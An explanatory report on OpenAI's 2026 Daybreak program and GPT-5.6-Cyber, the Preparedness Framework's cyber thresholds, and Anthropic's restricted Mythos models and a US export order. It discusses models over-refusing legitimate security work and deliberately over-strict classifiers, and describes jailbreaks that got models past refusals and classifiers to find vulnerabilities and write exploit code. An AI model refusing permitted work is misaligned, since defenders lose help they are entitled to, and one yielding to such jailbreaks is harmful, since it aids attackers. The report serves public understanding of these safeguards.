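# OpenAI's August 2026 expansion of Daybreak and the restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber

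## Why AI companies restrict cyber-capable models, and what OpenAI announced

Daybreak is OpenAI's program for giving vetted security professionals AI models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work than publicly available models have. On August 10, 2026, OpenAI split the program into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with lighter safeguards. Daybreak Red, the higher tier, offers models trained for security work, beginning with the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship general model of that summer, and trained it to do better at certain security tasks and refuse fewer of them. Only individuals and organizations that OpenAI has approved can use either tier. Much of the press coverage is dated August 11, and some trade reports, such as Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak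 with specialist cyber model* (2026), came out on August 12.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a small company makes appointment software for medical clinics. When a patient logs in and opens their appointment, the page's web address ends in a number, say 4171. The programmers forgot to make the server check that appointment 4171 belongs to the person asking for it, so anyone with a login can type 4172 instead and read a stranger's record. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. In this case, a ten-line script that tries every number in turn and saves each page would be an exploit.

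An attacker who can read records does not yet control the clinic's server. But suppose the page where staff upload their photographs also accepts any other file, including a program, and the server will run it. Patients cannot reach that page. If one of the exposed records contains a staff member's password-reset link, however, an attacker can use the link to log in as staff, upload a program and take over the server. An attack that joins several vulnerabilities in this way is called an exploit chain, and the result can be far worse than any one of them would suggest.

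Each of these flaws is called a zero-day as long as the software company doesn't know about it. The name refers to the number of days the company has had to work on a fix. Attackers prize zero-days because clinics have no fix to install.

If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaws first, she will normally use coordinated disclosure. She tells the company privately, the company writes a corrected version of the code, called a patch, and she withholds the details until clinics have had time to install it. An attacker can still compare the old code with the new, see which check the programmers added, and target clinics that have not updated. Speed therefore matters to both sides, because defenders want to find the flaws, fix them and install the patch before an attacker can find and exploit them.

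In a case from August, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could have chained together. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

### The same request from a defender or an attacker

Suppose someone pastes the code of the appointment page into an AI model and asks for a script that shows whether one patient can read another's records. The software company's tester has good reason to ask, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows how serious it is, and rerunning it after the patch shows whether the fix works. A thief who had the code would ask for the same script in the same words. The difference lies in who owns the server, whether the owner has agreed to the test, and what the sender will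 do with the result. Neither the code nor the request contains this information, and either person could claim to have permission.

This kind of work is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the capabilities that help defenders find and repair flaws can also help malicious actors exploit them and steal credentials.

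Some requests are easy to classify, since writing a patch is nearly always defensive and secretly taking passwords from a named stranger's laptop is nearly always not. Others are harder, such as requests for proof-of-concept exploits or for help with penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that in such areas defensive and offensive activity "can initially look similar", and that safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. More context helps. OpenAI also reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, which can help distinguish someone who spends three weeks on one codebase from someone who probes a new bank every evening. Such a review does little to help classify a new user's first request.

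So a company will make harmful mistakes whether its models tend to refuse too much or too little. Refusing too much leaves defenders without help that attackers may get elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusing too little lets people obtain exploits they could not have written themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts large-scale cyberattacks among the systemic risks of AI partly for this reason, citing the danger of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

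OpenAI justifies giving defenders more, despite that risk, mostly by arguing that they have a temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window", and should use it before strong offensive tools become common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that the company's tests suggested the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If that is right, releasing such a model widely helps defenders more than attackers, at least for a while. The argument is weakest for Daybreak Red, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to get better at building exploit chains, which is offensive work, so the case for releasing that model has to rest largely on who receives it.

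### Two layers that can stop a request

When a request to an OpenAI model fails on security grounds, one of two mechanisms has usually stopped it.

One is model-level refusal, in which OpenAI trains the model to decline certain kinds of help. This behaviour is stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned, so no other software is needed for it to decline.

The other is the set of system-level safeguards, separate classifiers and monitors around the model. A classifier is a program trained to sort material into categories such as "harmless" and "possible misuse". According to OpenAI, classifiers check the GPT-5.6 models' answers as the models produce them. In higher-risk cases, a warning can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and its context. If the larger model classifies the answer as disallowed, the user never receives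 it. For Sol and the smaller model Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which analyze the model's internal activity instead of its words and can intervene mid-answer. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account.

Companies use both trained refusals and classifiers because they fail in different ways. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model past its trained refusals, may produce an answer that a classifier still recognizes as an exploit. The model may also refuse a harmful request that the classifiers miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such complementary layers as typical practice among developers.

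For a program like Daybreak the more important difference is a practical one. A company can switch off an external classifier for one approved customer and leave it running for everybody else, with the same model serving them all. Refusals are harder to remove selectively, because they are part of the model, and the straightforward way to loosen them is to train a different one. The two tiers follow this division. Daybreak Blue takes the system-level guardrails away from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol itself still refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration tests of live production systems. Daybreak Red supplies a model with weaker refusals. (The division is not absolute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on a later model, describes a trained refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as high-risk.)

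### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding how dangerous a model is and therefore how much restriction it needs. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. The version that governed the August release, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated April 15, 2025.

The policy covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds in each: High, for capability that significantly increases existing risks, and Critical, for capability that creates a meaningful risk of a new kind with no ready precedent. The definitions for cybersecurity are:

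| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks | With tools but without human intervention, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or, from only a high-level goal, it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish |
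| The harm OpenAI has in mind | Existing kinds of attack become automated and far more numerous, which may upset the balance between offence and defence | A single actor causes a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| What the policy requires | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

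A "hardened" system is one that someone has made a serious effort to defend. The clinic software was not hardened at all. A model that could find exploitable flaws in hundreds of better-defended products and write the attack scripts for each would plausibly qualify as High. Its attacks would be of familiar kinds but would require far less human labour. To qualify as Critical, a model would have to be able either to break into many of the best-defended systems or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only the goal.

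The boundary between High and Critical is less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* says High includes models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds much like part of the definition of Critical. The remaining differences are how many systems a model can exploit, how severe the flaws are, and how much human help it needs. OpenAI applied this distinction to GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browser codebases, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of exploits, but under the test conditions it did not put together a complete working exploit chain by itself. OpenAI judged that it did not cross the Critical threshold.

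OpenAI makes these judgements about its own products. Test results inform a rating, but the policy also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and company leaders decide, though they may also do so without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the document does not discuss the details of the capability tests, so a reader cannot tell from the policy alone what score would move a model from one level to the other.

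OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High rather than Critical, the same rating as the model it came from, so the policy allowed its release with suitable safeguards. The rating drew more attention because three days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The halt that a Critical rating triggers lasts only until OpenAI has settled on safeguards it considers sufficient, and the company released Astra in September.

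### Three levers

A company with a model at the High level can adjust what the model can do, which requests it refuses, and who may use it.

Reducing what the model can do is the most thorough option. Developers can filter hacking material out of the training data or try to make a finished model unlearn it, and OpenAI lists both among its possible safeguards. But this makes the model less capable for every user, including those fixing software. A model that cannot recognize the missing check in the clinic software cannot help repair it. OpenAI says that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

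A company can change which requests the model fulfills by adjusting its refusals and classifiers. The model keeps its skill, but each request has to be allowed or blocked, which again raises the problem of telling a security tester from a thief.

Companies can get around that problem by limiting who may use the model and gathering information about users that a request doesn't provide. OpenAI calls this trust-based access, and its policy mentions identity verification, established customer relationships and measures to keep banned users from returning under new names.

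The policy lets OpenAI rely more on one safeguard and less on another. Under the policy, every plausible route from a malicious user to severe harm should have at least one adequate safeguard, which can be a model that reliably refuses, monitoring that catches the abuse in time, or access limited to people who will not attempt it. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI improved the model's ability at specialized tasks, made it refuse less often and gave fewer people access. OpenAI therefore relies on vetting and monitoring to prevent some of the misuse that refusals prevent in the public model.

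Vetting customers addresses misuse by people, but not harm that a model causes through its own unauthorized actions. The policy treats such harm as a separate danger with separate safeguards, such as isolating the model from other systems and overseeing each action. OpenAI acknowledged in the August announcement that models running with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment".

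## December 2025 to June 2026: from identity checks to the first Daybreak program

OpenAI started planning restricted access before it had rated any model High for cybersecurity. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), dated December 10, reported how quickly OpenAI's models had improved at capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and planned as if every new model might reach the High threshold.

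Such puzzles test isolated skills along a path set in advance, so a high score does not make a model a capable attacker. A real intruder has to run a whole campaign on a messy network without getting caught. Still, the score had nearly tripled in three months, and OpenAI had not yet decided which capabilities it could safely offer to everyone. It promised a trusted access program that would give qualifying cyberdefence customers tiered access to more of its models' capabilities.

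Nobody could join yet. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that security teams could run into restrictions when they imitated attackers, analyzed malware or stress-tested critical infrastructure, and that it was developing a pilot program for them.

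### February: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced the pilot on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model was the company's first to reach that level, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that possibility.

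The doubt came from the tests. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It used one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The model improved most clearly on Cyber Range, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step attacks inside a simulated network. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. But the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt the attacks, and Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in the lab's own benchmark of multi-stage operations. OpenAI regarded good results on its three tests as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient.

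OpenAI applied the safeguards by sorting security requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as educational questions, remained open to everyone. High-risk dual-use requests included complex exploitation and large-scale scanning of hardened systems. Harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or running malware on someone else's machines, remained prohibited for everyone.

Trusted Access for Cyber covered the high-risk dual-use class. Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, under monitoring. Frequent users of these capabilities often had to verify their identity through the program to keep that access, but most people never had to. OpenAI also sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Approved users could do penetration testing, exploit vulnerabilities in systems they had permission to test, take malware apart and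 study ways of evading detection.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also announced an invite-only route for research teams that needed models with still fewer restrictions. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It justified acting quickly with an early form of its "defender's window" argument, predicting that other developers would soon offer many cyber-capable models, including some that anyone could download.

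The system card contains a more practical reason for the program. OpenAI had tuned its monitor to catch as much dangerous material as possible, which also produced many false alarms. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the model answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer borderline cases, so these figures don't measure the error rate that users met. Still, they suggest that a security tester doing borderline work would set off the monitor repeatedly, and that knowing who the tester was would help more than further tuning.

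The monitor also did not block everything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to devise a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI acknowledged that vetting had limits too. The remaining risks it listed included a malicious user gaining trusted access, mistakes by the company that verified identities, and banned people returning under new names.

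### March and April: wider safeguards and GPT-5.4-Cyber

On March 5, OpenAI extended the High safeguards beyond its coding models to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model to carry them and says the approach built on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The change gave no one new permissions, but a person asking a security question in an ordinary chat could now run into the kind of safeguards that programmers had faced a month earlier.

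On April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It was the first model the company had trained specifically to be more permissive for approved users. OpenAI also said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and it divided the program into tiers. Ordinary members got existing models with fewer interruptions on dual-use work, while members in the highest tiers, who had to give further proof that they were defenders, could request the new model. OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

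GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and could do more. OpenAI highlighted binary reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Customers seldom have the source code of software they buy. With reverse engineering, a clinic's security staff, for example, could look for flaws in its appointment program without waiting for the software company.

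With the release, OpenAI also warned that it might limit the permissive models where it would see less of who was using them and why. This applied to business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers, and to developers who reached its models through another company's platform.

OpenAI explained its reasoning at the end of April in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan with five parts: wider access for defenders, coordination between government and industry, protection of the models themselves, continued control after release, and help for ordinary users. Most of its argument concerns wider access. OpenAI decided against treating these models as too dangerous for wide defensive use and giving them only to a very small number of approved partners. It argued that criminals already get real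 help from mid-level models and that the most advanced abilities will soon spread beyond a few American laboratories, so keeping them from most defenders would waste the time defenders have to prepare. The plan names no rival, although Anthropic had put its Mythos model into a restricted preview that same month.

Under the plan, OpenAI would offer access at every level of government and give priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, with finance among the first sectors. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities have no staff to run such a model, so OpenAI intended to reach them through security contractors and government-supported programs. It also wanted to extend the program to allied countries. Vetting and monitoring would become stricter as the model became more powerful or permissive. OpenAI reserved the right to cut a user's quota, require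 a new login, move the user to a lower tier or remove access.

The argument weakens the case for OpenAI's own restrictions, because the faster dangerous abilities spread, the less any restriction achieves. OpenAI could reply that a delay of some months is still worth having for the riskiest models, and its tiers make sense on that view. But then OpenAI and those who prefer a short list of partners disagree about how many people should have access, and the plan contains no estimate of how much risk each extra group of users would add. A week after publishing the plan, OpenAI released its most permissive model to a small group.

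### May: three access levels and the launch of Daybreak

That model was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released on May 7 as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. It was a variant of GPT-5.5, the general model that OpenAI had introduced two weeks earlier. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company described three levels of access:

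| Level | Who could use it | What OpenAI loosened | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | General users | Nothing; the standard safeguards applied | General and programming work, including ordinary code review |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted individuals and organizations | Classifiers blocked fewer defensive requests | Sorting and confirming vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, building detection tools, checking patches |
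| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with separate approval and stricter account controls | The model itself refused less | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming (imitating an attacker to test an organization's defences), and trying out exploits under controlled conditions |

In August, Daybreak Blue replaced the middle level and Daybreak Red the top one.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Default GPT-5.5 would either have its answer blocked or offer a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

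The second request was to run that exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to find weak points at the address, attack them and save the results. It tested the program against the local server. The printed request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the address, so OpenAI had to rely on vetting and monitoring.

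OpenAI stressed that it had mainly trained the preview to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thought benchmark gains mattered less than the model's apparent usefulness on long tasks, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch, running the tests and trying again.

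Stolen accounts became a greater concern as accounts gave access to more powerful models. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most capable and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting meant to resist phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into giving up a login. Organizations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11, the date of its announcement on X, which Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* and DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* both reproduce. Some later articles put the launch in June or November. The June error is understandable because OpenAI announced an expansion of the program that month in a much longer post.

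The launch brought OpenAI's models, its security partners and a tool called Codex Security under one name. Codex Security grew out of Aardvark, an agent OpenAI had been testing privately in December. The tool reads a codebase, works out how someone might attack it, checks whether suspected flaws are real and proposes patches for a person to review. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, companies could request a scan of their software, and the launch partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Oracle.

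OpenAI had described the same three model levels four days earlier, so the launch seems to have changed no one's permissions. Trusted Access still set the rules under the new name, and OpenAI called it the "governance model" for Daybreak on a help page current in mid-June. Applicants had to describe their organization and planned work. Approval for Trusted Access did not include GPT-5.5-Cyber, and customers could not secure that model by signing a contract. Approved users could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and they could not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

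### June: the full GPT-5.5-Cyber and the partner program

OpenAI relaxed the last of those rules for selected companies on June 22, when it also replaced the preview with the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It had trained this version to be more capable as well as more permissive. In OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company compared it with GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber |
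|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into exploits that run unauthorized code | 25.95% | 39.5% |

CyberMaterial, summarizing an article in *The Register*, mistakenly gave 81.8% as the score of the May preview. OpenAI reported that figure for the general model, GPT-5.5. The numbers therefore show what an approved user gained by moving up from GPT-5.5, but they don't show how much the model improved between May and June. The gain on CyberGym was small, but it was enough to put GPT-5.5-Cyber ahead of Claude Mythos 5, which scored 83.8% according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

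The gain on ExploitGym was much larger, with about 50% more successes. OpenAI called the model its strongest yet for finding vulnerabilities and helping to patch them, but none of the three benchmarks measures patching. The biggest improvement was in exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill an attacker would most want. That doesn't make OpenAI's description false, since testers need exploits too, but it helps explain why OpenAI kept the release limited to verified defenders, with stronger monitoring and review.

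OpenAI approved defenders to use GPT-5.5-Cyber separately from the new Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, and did not say how many it had approved. It displayed the logos of 28 partners in the program, including Accenture, IBM, Okta and Palo Alto Networks, and said that they could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, the middle level, in the products and services they sell. Their customers would benefit from the model without direct access to it. CyberMaterial also reported that only the program's approximately 30 members could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which seems to confuse the partners with the separately approved defenders.

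In the preceding month, OpenAI had also set up Trusted Access partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions such as ENISA, the bloc's cybersecurity agency. These partnerships gave allies the access that OpenAI had promised in its April plan.

### Patch the Planet

The third part of the June release dealt with a problem that wider access could make worse. OpenAI had begun to say that its models found vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them, as Riley noted in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is especially exposed. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a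 year. A team of that size cannot check thousands of AI-generated bug reports, many of them wrong.

Patch the Planet pays security engineers to do the checking. OpenAI founded it with the security company Trail of Bits and works with two others, HackerOne and Calif. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then look for flaws with OpenAI's models, confirm each one by hand, and write and test a patch. The maintainers decide what to accept. They also receive ChatGPT Pro, credits and, under some conditions, Codex Security. The engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber themselves, so a volunteer who maintained a small library could benefit from the restricted model without applying for it.

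The first week covered 19 projects, including the programming language Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers had merged 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which had led to a fix. More than 30 projects had joined by then. These figures leave out flaws that the engineers reported privately. The pull requests also include new tests and features, so the 37 merged changes did not necessarily all fix vulnerabilities.

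Engineers gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the goal of finding remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. In less than a day, the model set up a fuzzing lab, a collection of programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs and detect failures. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. In another case, the engineers privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, including one that could make saved cookies valid for more sites than they should be. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

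OpenAI's researchers were also using the company's models to find software flaws, and some of their findings show why it wanted to vet users. GPT-5.5-Cyber examined more than 30 million lines of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced 24 working exploits that would let someone with limited rights on a machine gain greater control of it. The company's safety testers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew.

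Trail of Bits reported that the models rated everything as critical unless someone gave them explicit guidance. Documents explaining what a project considers a security problem greatly reduced false alarms, but each project has to write its own. The company now thinks that finding bugs is easy and that the hard part is confirming them, judging their severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept.

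Later totals support this. On August 11, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 41 projects, 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted. By November 5, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* page listed 72 projects, 2,055 issues, 679 patches and 472 accepted patches. Maintainers quoted on that page praised the accuracy of the reports, though Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish. The effort was meant to get flaws fixed, but if both pages count in the same way, the number of issues without a patch more than doubled in those three months, from 595 to 1,376.

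## April to July 2026: Anthropic's restricted models and the US government's intervention

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the developer of the Claude models, at first gave far fewer users access to its restricted model than OpenAI did. On April 7, 2026, a week before OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, Anthropic introduced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Only organizations Anthropic chose could use it, through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

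### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Two of the eleven, Cisco and CrowdStrike, also became launch partners of Daybreak a month later. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic asked the partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

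Anthropic covered much of the early cost with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also chained together flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of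 the machine.

The most widely quoted result came from Mozilla, which reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* reproduced Mozilla's post. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. But SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that Mozilla's advisory credited Claude with only three CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla also thought that an elite human researcher could have found every one, so the result is better evidence of how much code the model can search than of a skill no human has.

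Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* relayed a report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had approved only a short list of organizations. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations to the list and that its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

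*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the added organizations, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other outlets identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

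### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos. It required data from both models to be kept for 30 days, including data from business customers, so that it could investigate misuse.

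Anthropic deliberately made Fable's classifiers stricter than necessary. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who narrowly gets past the classifiers should then reach only material in this margin. Anthropic most feared a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers had not found one in more than 1,000 hours of a paid bug hunt, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

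OpenAI trains its cyber models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, separately. Anthropic's method is simpler, but it leaves any trained refusals in place for Mythos users too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for approved security users, still warns them to expect some refusals of permitted work. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it retrained the model for Daybreak Red.

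The designs also differ in what a successful jailbreak exposes. Someone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards has the model that Glasswing partners use. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a jailbreaker who gets past the classifiers still has to overcome the model's trained refusals, and even then does not get the extra exploit training that went into GPT-5.6-Cyber. Keeping the models separate gives OpenAI another model to train, test and protect from theft. Daybreak Blue doesn't require an additional model, because it works much like Mythos.

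### The order of June 12

Three days after the release, the US government restricted both Claude models. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Then, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding on a June 11 call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' leading models.

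Accounts of the next day conflict. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. It also cites an official who said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

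The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including the American defenders who used Mythos 5.

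### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a license to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

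The order assumed that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Fable's users receive answers, but never the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might use enough of the answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because people can also reverse-engineer a compiled program's source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs.

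The second ground also matched the order poorly. The regulation concerns certain military-intelligence users in certain countries, while the order applied to every foreign national in the world. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

### What the government feared and what researchers disputed

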